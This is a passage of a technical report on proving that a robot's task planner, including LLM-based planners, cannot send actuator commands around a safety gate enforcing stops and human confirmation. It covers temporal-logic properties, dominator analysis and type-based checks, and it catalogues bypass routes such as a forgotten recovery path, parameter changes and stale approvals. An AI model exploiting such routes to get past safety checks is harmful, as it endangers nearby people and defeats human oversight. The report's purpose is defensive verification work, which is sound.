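# Proving that a robot's task planner cannot bypass safety stops or human confirmation

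## How does a robot's plan become motion, and where can it be stopped?

A robot's task planner is the software that chooses the robot's next actions. Some task planners search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Others are behaviour trees, hand-written hierarchies of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly, and some are now large language models. Separate programs turn each chosen action into actuator commands, the messages or calls that make a motor, gripper or tool move. Along this path, engineers add checks meant to keep the robot from driving while a safety stop is in force and from starting certain actions before a person has agreed. Such a check protects people only if no command can bypass it. Engineers therefore try to prove that every actuator command the software could send goes through the check first, a property called complete mediation.

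### From an instruction to a turning wheel

A wheeled robot with one arm fetches tools in a workshop. A joiner asks it for the marking knife. The task planner breaks the request into actions: drive to the tool wall, pick up the knife, drive to the bench, hand over the knife. A second program, the executor, starts these actions one at a time and checks whether each succeeds. "Drive to the bench" doesn't specify how the wheels should move, so a motion controller uses the robot's position and sensor readings to work out, many times a second, how fast the base should roll and turn. The motor driver converts those speeds into electric current for the motors that turn the wheels.

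Real systems divide the work in much the same way, though the terms vary. *Navigation Concepts*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source navigation package Nav2, describes planners and controllers as central to a navigation task, but a planner in Nav2 computes a path across the floor rather than choosing tasks. Nav2 also has recoveries, which are routines that get the robot out of a bad situation, for instance by turning on the spot. Recoveries are important in what follows because they are a second source of motion.

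Language models have changed the top of this stack. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model takes a request in ordinary language, along with sensor data, and splits the request into steps. A translation module turns the steps into something the robot can execute, the hardware carries it out, and the observed result goes back to the model so that it can correct the plan. The translation module may produce calls to a programming interface, Python scripts or primitive motor controls. The choice matters for a proof because engineers can list every function the model can call through a fixed interface, whereas a script is a new program, with branches and loops, that nobody has examined before the robot runs it. At the bottom of the stack, a wheel still turns only when the driver receives a command, so an engineer who can show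 that all commands pass a check just above the driver does not have to predict what the model will produce.

People and programs can interrupt the robot at any of these levels, but the effects differ. Cancelling the task in the planner removes the actions still to come, but it does not recall a command already sent or affect motion that began elsewhere. Cutting power to the motors halts everything, whichever program sent the command. Commands at lower levels contain less information about the task. For example, a command to extend the arm at 0.2 metres per second does not specify whether the gripper holds a knife or a tape measure. The arm can be halted without that information, but it is impossible to ask a person's permission for the knife alone. The workshop robot therefore has a gate, the one component that decides whether an actuator command may go through, between the executor and the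 driver, and the executor labels each command with the action it serves.

### Stops, resets and confirmations

A safety stop brings the robot to a safe state and holds it there until a person resets it. The two common kinds are emergency stops and protective stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, normally by hitting a red button on a yellow background. A protective stop comes from a device, such as a light curtain when someone breaks its beam or a switch on a door in the fence. In a 2015 guide to industrial robots, the German accident insurers' association DGUV calls for a separate physical input for each kind. Robots can also trigger protective stops themselves, after hitting an obstacle or when they cannot follow their programmed path.

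A stop latches if it stays in force after its cause has gone. Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to latch. The stop command must persist after the person lets go of the button, until someone deliberately releases the device, and the release may only permit a restart, never cause one. DGUV likewise asks for a separate start control. After an emergency stop, the machine therefore can't move again until someone releases the button and someone starts it.

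Practice is less uniform for protective stops. *Ignoring Robot Stops*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, forbids programs from clearing these stops automatically and treats doing so as abuse that voids the warranty, on the grounds that a program that resets its own stops hides the faults behind them. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace regulator OSHA, describes a monitored stop in which the robot halts with its motors still powered when a worker steps in. The robot may resume by itself once the system has confirmed that the space is empty. These positions are compatible because the stops have different causes. After a collision, the obstacle may still be there undetected, whereas sensors can keep checking that no worker is in the space. However, this report does not count a halt that ends by itself as a safety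 stop, so a proof about safety stops does not cover it.

A single safety function can contain both sorts of behaviour. In *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues design one for a firefighting drone. Its safe state is a flight back to base, because the drone would fall if it cut its motors. If the radio link drops, the drone heads back but may resume its mission when the link returns. The low-battery alarm latches, so it persists until the drone has reached base and someone has recharged, reset and restarted it. The function runs on a separate computer and has one output, which is either permissive or restrictive. The restrictive value corresponds to an absence of power, so a dead safety computer has the same effect as an alarm.

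Human confirmation is a person's recorded consent to one specific action, which the robot must have before that action starts. A stop ends motion, whereas a confirmation permits it. The robot therefore carries on unless someone presses the stop, but the joiner does not get the knife unless someone confirms that action. The Machinery Regulation contains a modest version of this requirement. Where one control can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and, where necessary, request confirmation.

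Industrial robots have long had a cruder form of permission called the enabling device. It is a switch that a technician holds while working near the arm. The robot can move only while the technician keeps the switch in its middle position, so letting go or clenching the hand in panic stops it. Pressing the switch must not start any motion, because a separate start key does that. DGUV concedes that the start key need not meet the same reliability requirements as the enabling device, so if the key fails in the "on" state, the arm can start moving as soon as the technician takes hold of the switch.

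An enabling device covers any movement the robot makes while the technician holds the device. A confirmation covers only the action that was confirmed, so permission to hand the joiner a marking knife does not extend to the chisel the joiner asks for next. Resetting the robot after a stop allows it to move again but does not confirm that it may hand over the knife.

### Nodes, topics and two kinds of graph

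The workshop robot runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is a framework for connecting programs. ROS's *Nodes* describes a node as a participant in the network that should do one logical thing. Nodes may share a process or run on different machines, and they find one another through a distributed discovery process. They communicate mostly over topics, which are named channels. A node publishes messages to a topic, and every node subscribed to it receives them. According to ROS's *Launch*, a launch file specifies which programs to start, on which machine, and with what arguments and configuration. It is also the nearest thing to a definition of the whole robot. *The High-Assurance ROS Framework* (Santos, Cunha and Macedo, 2021) notes that ROS has no well-defined concept of a system or application, so users of the analysis tool HAROS define one by listing launch files.

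Most of the trouble in this subject comes from the anonymity of topics. According to ROS's *Topics*, any number of nodes may publish on the same topic, and a subscriber generally receives a message without the sender's identity, although this can be found out. The designers wanted this anonymity because it lets developers swap one publisher for another without changing the rest of the system. It also means that, to a motor driver, a well-formed command from the wrong sender looks like any other command.

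Engineers use two diagrams to analyze a single program. A control-flow graph shows the program's blocks of code and the possible jumps between them. In a small gate, for example, a block that checks whether a confirmation exists might lead to one block that forwards the command and another that discards it. A call graph shows which functions may call which, so it helps an engineer find every place from which the program could reach the function that sends commands. Both diagrams cover only one program. When the executor publishes a message and the gate reacts to it, no function in the executor calls a function in the gate, so neither program's call graph shows the link.

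### The workshop robot and its forgotten path

The robot has five nodes. Its motion controller is a part of the executor and not a node of its own.

| Node | Task | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turns a request into a list of actions | To the executor |
| Executor | Carries out the actions one by one and computes the motion for each | To the gate |
| Gate | Blocks all motion during a safety stop; blocks the handover of a blade until a person confirms it | To the driver |
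| Driver | Turns actuator commands into motor current | To the motors |
| Recovery | Frees the robot when it is stuck | To the driver |

Ordinary commands go from planner to executor to gate to driver. The recovery routine, in the last row of the table, bypasses the gate by mistake. A developer wrote it early on, when the executor still published directly on the driver's topic. Later the team added the gate and moved the executor's output to a new topic that only the gate reads, but they forgot to move recovery's output too. If the executor reports no progress for thirty seconds, recovery still publishes "back away" straight to the driver.

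Suppose the joiner presses the stop button, which on this robot sends a signal to the gate, and then kneels behind the robot to pick up some screws. The gate correctly blocks every command from the executor, and the robot stands still. After thirty seconds without progress, the executor reports that it is stuck, recovery sends its command, and the robot reverses into the joiner with the safety stop still latched. A slow answer to the confirmation question can trigger the same routine while the robot is holding a knife. The robot lacks what OSHA's glossary calls single point of control, which means that when one source has control of the robot, only that source can start motion and no other can override it.

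Something close to this happens with real robots. Nav2 includes a collision monitor, an independent safety node that, like the gate, filters the controller's velocity commands. In a robotics forum question, *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, Michael wrote that after the monitor had stopped his robot, the only way he had found to move it again was to send velocity commands directly to the robot. He reasonably wanted to reverse away from an obstacle in front, and he asked whether there was a recommended way to do it. If a developer automated his workaround, they would be building the forgotten path.

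Commands for recovery motion can also end up on a separate route by accident. In *BasicNavigator Spin action*, gregory_sin reported that a Stretch 3, also a wheeled robot with one arm, would not turn 90 degrees on command. A reply traced the failure to the server that runs such manoeuvres, which was publishing on a different topic from the one the robot's base expected. The mismatch bypassed no safety check, and it came to light because the robot visibly failed to turn.

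The workshop robot's mistake gives no such sign. Suppose the robot gets stuck for thirty seconds on one errand in a thousand, independently each time. A test campaign of 500 errands then has a probability of 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent, of never triggering the recovery routine, and the team would need almost 3,000 errands to reduce that probability to 5 per cent. In service, at forty errands a day, the routine would run about once every 25 days. OSHA warns of this pattern in industrial robots, whose programs often contain movements so infrequent that they surprise people.

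Even a test that triggers recovery will probably pass. On an open floor, the robot gets stuck, backs away and carries on as intended, and nothing in its behaviour shows that the command bypassed the gate. The fault shows only if a stop is in force during recovery. Testers do press the stop button, but they see the robot halt and reset the button within a few seconds, long before the thirty seconds are up. A tester who knew about the routine could set up this combination in a minute. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that designs that leave out a failure mode may pass nominal tests and become hazardous later, when the situation nobody considered arises.

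Inspecting the running robot may not help either. ROS's *Understanding topics* shows a command that prints how many publishers a topic has, and a count of two on the driver's topic would reveal the mistake. But a ROS program can create a publisher at any moment, as Santos and colleagues note, and the recovery routine creates its own only when it has something to send, so the count is one until the robot gets stuck. An engineer can find the line that creates the second publisher in the source code without running the robot.

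## What exactly has to be proved?

"The planner cannot bypass the safety check" is too vague to prove. The workshop robot's recovery routine violates it by sending commands around the gate. The check also fails if the gate asks for a confirmation and ignores the answer, or if a command changes between the check and the motor. Engineers need a separate statement ruling out each fault, because a method that finds one can miss the others.

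### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers had to make the same idea precise half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to get at secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The reference monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

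The workshop robot's gate is a reference monitor for actuator commands, and the recovery routine violates the requirement that the system always invoke it. Anderson argues that a program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. This applies even if the team deliberately exempts recovery because it considers the routine harmless. The HIS 635 computer did not meet this standard. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but lifted the restriction for most of the operating system, which acted on the users' behalf. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was too large to analyse as part of the monitor. A robot team that exempts a whole navigation package has the same problem.

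Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that someone protects the equipment and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. A proof about the gate therefore doesn't show that it was the joiner who pressed "confirm", or that the wire from the stop button is intact.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the demand for constant checking its usual name, complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, phases that designers tend to forget. They also required a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which subscribers to ROS topics generally don't have.

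"Every command" needs a definition too. *ROSClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for connecting language-model agents to ROS robots, lists ways around a gate that checks only velocity messages: other command topics, unvetted services and actions (ROS's mechanisms for requests and for longer tasks), and parameter changes. If a program can raise the driver's speed scaling through a parameter, it can speed up the workshop robot without sending a new velocity message, so the proof has to count that parameter change as an actuator command. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes two gates for robots run by large pretrained models, one that screens plans and one that constrains low-level commands regardless of how the plan was produced. Complete mediation of actuator commands concerns the second gate.

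### Traces and symbols

A trace is a list of events in the order in which they happen. Six kinds of event are enough for the workshop robot:

- `check(n, c)`: the gate checks command number n, whose content is c
- `yes(n)`: the gate approves command n
- `send(n, c)`: command n reaches the driver with content c
- `expire(n)`: the approval of command n lapses
- `stop`: someone or something triggers a safety stop
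- `reset`: a person resets the robot

`send(n)` leaves out the command's content where it doesn't matter, and `send` means any command. Each command has its own number. If a command reaches the driver without one, the proof assigns it a new number that the gate has never checked.

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about traces. It uses ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then". `G p` means that p holds now and at every later step, and `F p` means that p holds now or at some later step. `p U q`, read "p until q", means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains for robot tasks. The weak until, `p W q`, is also true if q never holds and p holds forever. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, often uses the weak until.

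Weak until (`W`) and strong until (`U`) give different results for a robot that someone stops on Friday and scraps on Monday without a reset. `¬send W reset` is true because no command reached the robot's driver after the stop, but `¬send U reset` is false because it also requires a reset to happen eventually.

### Five properties

| Property | In words | Formula, for every n |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | No command reaches the driver before the gate has checked it | `¬send(n) W check(n)` |
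| Dependence | A command under check waits for a yes | `G(check(n) → (¬send(n) W yes(n)))` |
| Identity | The driver receives the content that the gate checked | `G(check(n, c) → G ¬send(n, d))`, for all d ≠ c |
| Freshness | A command whose approval has lapsed does not go out | `G(expire(n) → G ¬send(n))` |
| Latching | After a stop, no command goes out until a reset | `G((stop ∧ ¬reset) → (¬send W reset))` |

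None of the five properties follows from the other four, because for each one the workshop robot can produce a trace that violates it and satisfies the rest.

**Precedence.** The numbers are essential here. The catalogue's formula for "S precedes P" is `¬P W S`. Without numbers it would become `¬send W check`, and a single check when the robot is switched on would satisfy it for the rest of the day. The violating trace has one event:

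`send(1, back away)`

A cable has caught a wheel and nobody has pressed stop. After thirty seconds, recovery sends its command. The gate has checked nothing, so dependence and identity do not apply. No approval has lapsed, and no stop is in force.

An equivalent formula, `G(send(n) → O check(n))`, refers to the past. Here O ("once") means now or at some earlier step. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses past-time operators in a gate for language-model agents that call software tools. These operators suit a gate because its decisions must be based on what has already happened.

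Precedence can hold even if the gate runs the wrong check. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger's 2002 study of the Linux kernel, *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, distinguishes complete mediation, where some check comes before the operation, from complete authorization, where all the checks required for that operation do. Handing over a knife requires a check for stops and a check for the joiner's confirmation, so `check(n)` should stand for both.

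**Dependence.** Here the gate runs its check, and the command goes out without a yes:

`check(2, extend arm) · send(2, extend arm)`

This can happen when code logs a refusal but forwards the command anyway, or when it treats a timeout as consent. Many engineers would write the requirement more simply as "every command follows a yes", or `G(send(n) → O yes(n))`. This is stronger than the version in the table, and it implies precedence because only a check can produce a yes. The table's version applies only to commands that the gate has begun to check, which makes it easier to tell which fault has occurred.

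The direction of such a requirement is easy to get wrong. *Verification of system-wide safety properties of ROS applications*, by Carvalho, Cunha and colleagues, uses a specification language with separate words for the two directions, "causes" and "requires". In its example, a danger reading causes a controller to publish a "stop" message. When the researchers checked whether every "stop" message requires an earlier danger reading, their tool found a counterexample, because nothing in the specification kept the controller from publishing "stop" at other times. Similarly, a test in which approved commands reach the motors does not show that a command requires approval.

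**Identity.** The gate approves one command and the driver receives another:

`check(3, extend arm at 0.2 m/s) · yes(3) · send(3, extend arm at 0.8 m/s)`

This can happen if the gate checks a value in shared memory and the executor overwrites that value before the gate forwards it. Zhang and colleagues had to rule out the equivalent in Linux, where a program may assign a new object to a variable after the check. Specification languages express identity by comparing values. Carvalho and colleagues can require that a nonzero command carry the same value as an earlier message from the operator's controls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a rule that an agent may read a file only after opening a file of the same name. If the gate changes commands, for instance by capping speed, the engineer has to compare what the driver receives with the capped version.

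**Freshness.** The approval was genuine, but it no longer applies:

`check(4, extend arm) · yes(4) · expire(4) · send(4, extend arm)`

A confirmation can be out of date by the time the robot acts. The joiner confirms the handover of the knife, then turns away to answer the phone while the command waits in a queue. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a factory planner, built on a language model, that decides to restart a conveyor. The model needs about a second, and then the proposal may wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, someone pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed when it arrives, but a person may now have their hands in the machinery. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes the same problem in self-adaptive systems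 supervised by a language model, where the approval refers to the situation at the time of the check but the system keeps changing until the action starts.

The team has to decide what makes an approval lapse. A time limit is the simplest choice, but on its own it leaves the approval valid if a pause comes one millisecond after the decision. An approval should also lapse when the situation changes or a person withdraws consent. It should lapse after one use too, so that a command can't go out twice on the same approval.

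The gate must also detect that an approval has lapsed. D'Agati and colleagues compared several places for the last check, using software controllers and both emulated and physical equipment. A check against a copy of the controller's state always left a gap, missing pauses made between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after submission. A check inside the controller that held the original state closed the gap. Even there, checking only whether the line was paused let a command through if someone had already lifted the pause. The controller rejected such a command only when it carried the version number of the state it was based on. The freshness formula requires this stricter behaviour, since command n must never go out after `expire(n)`, even if the situation returns to what it was.

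**Latching.** In this trace the check, the answer, the content and the approval's age are all in order:

`stop · check(5, roll forward) · yes(5) · send(5, roll forward)`

Perhaps the gate program crashed after the stop, and restarting it cleared the variable that recorded the stop. The formula is the catalogue's "after Q until R" pattern for the absence of an event, and it depends on `reset` meaning an act by a person. If software could produce `reset`, recovery could reset the robot and back it into the joiner while still satisfying the formula.

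A stop should also cancel every open approval. Otherwise the robot could get approval for a movement, stop, and then carry out that movement as soon as the joiner reset the robot. Latching doesn't prevent this, because the command goes out after the reset. The EU's Machinery Regulation forbids it, since releasing an emergency stop must never cause a restart.

### When the stop comes after the check

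Suppose the gate approves and forwards a command at time zero, the joiner presses the stop button 3 milliseconds later, and the command reaches the driver after 5 milliseconds. The gate checked the command properly, and precedence holds. Latching fails, and the gate could not have prevented it, because the command had already left. Any robot with a delay between gate and driver can produce this trace, so the team can't prove the latching formula as it stands in the table. What it can hope to prove is a version with a time limit δ:

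`G(send → ¬(¬reset S>δ stop))`

The expression `p S q`, read "p since q", means that q happened at some point in the past and p has held ever since. The subscript on S requires q to have happened more than δ ago. The whole formula means that no command reaches the driver if a stop occurred more than δ ago and nobody has reset the robot since.

On the workshop robot, the stop signal might take up to 20 milliseconds to reach the gate, the gate might take 10 to react, and a command already on its way might take another 10 to arrive. δ is then 40 milliseconds, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 2 centimetres in that time. These times aren't in the program's source code, so someone has to derive upper limits for them from the processor, the operating system and the network.

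The robot may also keep rolling after the gate has blocked every command, because many drivers hold the last speed they received. Either the driver must cut the current or the gate must send a zero-speed command. In the second case, `send` must not include commands that only bring the robot to a halt. Carvalho and colleagues make this exception in their example, where the controller may publish only zeros while the danger lasts. Halting needs a separate formula, `G(stop → F≤τ halted)`, which means that the robot stands still within time τ of every stop. *Bounded Response*, from another pattern catalogue, gives this form for any reaction with a maximum delay.

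### Safety, liveness and deadlines

All five properties are safety properties in a technical sense that has nothing to do with injury. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact by treating a property as a set of infinite executions:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
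- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

Precedence is a safety property because once a command the gate never checked reaches the driver, nothing the robot does afterwards can repair the violation. The same reasoning applies to the other four, and to latching with a time limit.

Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. Engineers usually prove a safety property with an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. For the gate, the invariant might be "whenever the program reaches the forwarding line, the stop flag is clear and the answer for this command is yes". A liveness proof typically needs a quantity that shrinks with each step and can't shrink forever.

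A robot that never moves satisfies all five properties. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) makes the general point that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. The team will therefore also want a liveness property, `G(yes(n) → F(send(n) ∨ expire(n)))`, meaning that every approved command eventually goes out or loses its approval. This doesn't conflict with latching as long as a stop makes open approvals expire.

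Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The ordinary until operator, U, combines one of each. If the team wrote the latching requirement with U by mistake, it would have to prove both that no command goes out before the reset and that someone will eventually reset the robot. No analysis of the software can prove the second part, because it depends on what a person will do.

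A stopping deadline behaves more like a safety property than a liveness property. "The robot halts within half a second" is violated permanently once half a second passes without a halt, whereas "the robot eventually halts" can't be violated at any particular moment, because the robot might still halt later. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without this condition, a trace in the formal model could contain infinitely many steps before the deadline, and there would be no step at which the robot was too late. Real time keeps advancing, so engineers can treat the deadline as a safety property, though its proof still depends on the timing limits.

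### A passed check and a correct rule

Precedence, dependence, identity and freshness show that commands go through the gate's decision, but not that the decision was a good one. A gate that approves every request can satisfy all four. Anderson similarly divided the certification of a secure computer into a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the actual system corresponds to the model.

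The experiments by Sankar and colleagues give an idea of how far formal rules can fall short of a written policy. They had language models handle customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, each with a written policy, and turned the parts that a gate could enforce into 45 formal rules. The models made at least 33 calls that broke these rules and changed customers' records or orders when there was no gate, and none when there was. But the strongest model tested, judging whether the calls complied with the written policies, still flagged 5.6 per cent of the runs with the gate, compared with 9.7 per cent without it. These figures are rough, because the judge makes mistakes and also graded its own runs, but the formal rules covered only part of the written policies.

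Translating a policy into formal rules can also change its meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. These percentages may not apply to rules for a gate, since that language describes planning problems. But the danger remains, because a proof tool will accept a well-formed rule even if it doesn't mean what its author intended.

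The workshop robot's rule is that a person must confirm the handover of a blade. Suppose the team implements it as a list of blades that includes the marking knife and the chisels but omits the awl, because nobody thought of a spike as a blade. The robot then hands over the awl, point first, without asking, even though all five properties hold. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing such decisions on permission rather than exclusion, which here means listing the tools the robot may hand over freely and requiring confirmation for everything else. If the team then forgot the awl, the robot would ask before handing it over. Forgetting the tape measure would lead to an unnecessary question, which the joiner would probably complain about the same day.

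## How does static analysis show that every path in a program passes the check?

Static analysis covers paths that tests rarely reach, such as the one through the recovery routine. The simplest method is to search a program's control-flow graph for a path on which it sends a command without first going through the check. For now, we can treat the workshop robot's software as a single program, with recovery as one of its branches.

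### Dominators

The program has six blocks: E (entry), P (plan), C (check), H (halt), R (recovery) and S (send). It can jump from E to P, from P to C or R, from C to S or H, and, on the forgotten path, from R to S.

Block d dominates block n if every path from the entry to n goes through d. Every block also dominates itself. Cooper, Harvey and Kennedy, in *A Simple, Fast Dominance Algorithm*, trace the idea to a 1959 paper on flow diagrams by Reese Prosser. If Dom(n) is the set of blocks that dominate n, two equations determine all the sets:

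```
Dom(E) = {E}
Dom(n) = {n} ∪ (intersection of Dom(p) over all predecessors p of n)
```

A predecessor of n is a block that can jump to n. The equations use an intersection because a path can reach n through any predecessor, so a block is unavoidable on the way to n only if it is unavoidable on the way to every predecessor.

| Block | Predecessors | Dominators |
|---|---|---|
| E | none | E |
| P | E | E, P |
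| C | P | E, P, C |
| R | P | E, P, R |
| H | C | E, P, C, H |
| S | C, R | E, P, S |

For S, the calculation is {S} ∪ ({E, P, C} ∩ {E, P, R}) = {E, P, S}. C is missing, so the program can bypass the check. Suppose the team repairs the program by making recovery jump to C instead of S. C then has the predecessors P and R, and its dominators are still E, P and C. S has only C as a predecessor, so its dominators become E, P, C and S. C is now among them, so every path to sending a command passes the check.

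If there is only one gate, the team can get the same answer by deleting C from the graph and searching for a route from E to S. In the faulty program, the search finds the route E, P, R, S, from which the developer can also see what to fix. Cooper and colleagues describe such methods dating from 1969 onwards.

Most robot programs contain loops, so a block's set of dominators can depend on blocks further down. The usual algorithm starts by assuming that every block dominates every other, then recomputes the sets until a full pass changes nothing. Because the sets start too large and shrink, a robot team that stopped early might conclude that a check was unavoidable when it wasn't. In a five-node example from Cooper and colleagues, the first pass leaves one node with a dominator that the second pass removes. Jiang (2021), in *A data flow analysis algorithm for computing dominators*, formalised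 Cooper and colleagues' faster version of the algorithm and proved it sound and complete. The two algorithms that Cooper and colleagues compared processed 50,000 to 200,000 nodes per second, so speed is not an obstacle.

Loops cause a second difficulty. Suppose a developer lets S jump back to itself so that the program can update the speed ten times a second without going through the gate each time. C still dominates S, because the program must pass C before it first reaches S, but every command after the first goes out unchecked. The precedence formula without command numbers has the same weakness. The search for a bypass therefore has to start wherever the program creates or changes a command, as well as at the entry. In this example, S itself creates the new command, and the path from S back to S avoids C.

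### The permitted branch

If C dominates S, the program always runs the check before it sends the command, but it may still send a command that the check rejected. For example, the code might log the rejection and then continue to the send because a return statement is missing.

To catch this mistake, the engineer gives each answer its own block. C now jumps to Y if the gate permits the command and to N if it refuses. Y leads to S, and N leads to H. The forgotten line adds a jump from N to S, which gives

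```
Dom(S) = {S} ∪ ({E, P, C, Y} ∩ {E, P, C, N}) = {E, P, C, S}
```

C still dominates S, but Y doesn't. The test should therefore require Y to dominate S, which corresponds to dependence, the property that a command under check waits for a yes. The graph must also include less obvious paths out of the check, such as the one taken when the check fails with an error and an error handler elsewhere resumes the program just before S.

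Someone still has to read the condition that separates Y from N. If a programmer writes "not equal" instead of "equal", the graph keeps the same shape, but the gate allows exactly the commands it should refuse.

The opposite problem is that a control-flow graph usually contains paths that no execution can take. Suppose a program runs the check only if the variable `moving` is true, later sends the command only if `moving` is true, and doesn't change `moving` in between. The graph still contains a path that skips the check and sends the command, so an analysis that treats every path as possible raises a false alarm. A path-sensitive analysis tracks such conditions and discards the impossible path. The computation grows quickly, because twenty independent two-way branches in a row make about a million paths.

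### Across function calls

Real programs spread these blocks over many functions. The executor and recovery might both call a function named `publish`, which contains the send but no check. Within `publish`, only the function's first lines dominate the send, so an engineer has to look at the callers to tell whether the missing check is a fault.

One approach joins the functions' graphs into a single graph, with a jump from each call to the start of the called function and another from that function's end back to the caller. If a tool doesn't match each return with its call, it will also consider paths that enter `publish` from the executor and return into recovery. No execution can follow such a path, so any alarm it causes is false.

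Another approach is to summarise each function once. The summary of `publish` would be "requires a checked command". A function that calls `publish` without doing the check inherits that requirement, and the same rule applies to its callers. If the requirement reaches a function that creates commands without checking them, the tool has found a violation. Both approaches depend on knowing which function each call reaches, which isn't always clear from the source code.

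Earlier versions of Java and .NET used stack inspection, which looked across function calls while the program ran. Before a dangerous operation, the system searched back through the chain of functions in progress. It allowed the operation only if it found a function that had switched on the required privilege, and if that function and every later one in the chain were entitled to the privilege. *A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Stack Inspection* (Banerjee and Naumann, 2013) illustrates this with a password file. An ordinary user's code can't directly call the function that writes to the file, but it can call the system's password-changing function, which switches on the privilege itself.

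Banerjee and Naumann's static analysis proves that such checks never fail in a given program, so a compiler can safely remove them. It does not prove that each dangerous operation has a check in front of it, which complete mediation requires. They leave that to code inspection or other analyses. A robot program with no checks at all would pass their analysis because it contains no check that could fail.

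### Types that record the check

An engineer can attach the result of the check to the command itself instead of following paths. A type qualifier is an extra label on a variable's type, such as `const` in C. In *A Theory of Type Qualifiers*, Foster, Fähndrich and Aiken developed a general framework for such labels and describe them as a simple form of subtyping. For the robot, the labels are "checked" and "unchecked". A checked command can be used anywhere an unchecked one is allowed, but an unchecked command can't be used where a checked one is required.

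The engineer marks new commands as unchecked and declares that `send` accepts only checked ones. The tool then works out the labels of the variables in between, through as many function calls as necessary, and reports every place where an unchecked command might arrive at `send`. Fraser, Petroni and Arbaugh, in *Applying Flow-sensitive CQUAL to Verify MINIX Authorization Check Placement*, explain the method with a function that has a parameter for skipping the check. A version for the workshop robot looks like this:

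```
void send(checked Command c);
checked Command check(Command c);    // halts the robot if the answer is no

void drive(unchecked Command c, bool recovering) {
    if (!recovering)
        c = check(c);
    send(c);                         // reported: c may be unchecked
}
```

The tool can't predict the value of `recovering`, so it assumes both cases are possible. In this program they are, so the report is a real violation.

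The variable `c` starts as unchecked and becomes checked halfway through the function. A flow-sensitive tool can track this change. A flow-insensitive tool gives each variable a single label for the whole function, so the engineer needs a workaround.

Typestate extends this idea by giving each value a state that changes as the program uses it and determines which operations are legal. A command could go from "new" to "checked" to "sent", with `send` legal only in the "checked" state. Sending the same command twice is then an error, so typestate catches the loop at S and enforces the rule that an approval covers one use. The tool has to detect when two variables refer to the same command, because sending it through one must change its state for the other. Typestate can't establish that an approval is still fresh, because the joiner may have turned away or pressed stop, and those events happen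 outside the program. The code must test for them, and the analysis can only show that the test is there.

A team can get much of this from an ordinary compiler by designing the interface so that only the gate can construct a sendable command. The gate's module defines a type, say `PermittedCommand`, and keeps the means of creating it private, and `send` accepts only that type. Other code can obtain a `PermittedCommand` only by submitting a request to the gate, which returns one if it permits the request and nothing if it refuses. A recovery routine that tries to send a raw command won't compile. The design also handles the permitted branch, because a refusal leaves the program with nothing to send. If the object contains the full command and no code can alter it, the driver receives what the gate checked, so identity holds as well. The `check` function in the example by Fraser and colleagues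 comes close to this design, since it returns either a usable reference to an object or none.

With this interface, engineers no longer have to follow every path through the planner and executor. Instead, they have to read the gate's module and establish that `send` is the only function that can reach the motors, so that no other code opens the driver's serial port directly. They also have to rule out ways around the type system. C lets a programmer treat almost any piece of memory as a `PermittedCommand`, and other languages have their own loopholes. If code can copy the object, it can use one approval twice. The protection applies only within the program, since a message on a topic is only data and any node can compose it.

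### The Linux study

These methods apply to any program, including a robot's. In the trials described from here on, researchers analysed operating systems, phones and servers that give language models access to tools. None of the programs they analysed controlled a robot.

The founding example is the 2002 study of the Linux kernel by Zhang and colleagues. Linux developers were adding Linux Security Modules, a framework of hooks that each call a security policy to decide whether an operation may go ahead. The developers had placed the hooks throughout the kernel by hand, and the researchers wanted to verify that a hook came before every operation on the kernel's sensitive objects, such as files, sockets and shared memory.

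The same three researchers explain why this was hard in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002). A system could check requests at the system-call interface, where all requests from user programs enter the kernel, but the kernel might then act on a different object from the one it had checked. Placing hooks next to the operations avoids this problem, but leaves no single entrance to guard. A robotics team has the same difficulty if it scatters safety checks through its code instead of using one gate.

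The method had seven steps for each variable that refers to a sensitive object:

1. Find the function that initialises the variable.
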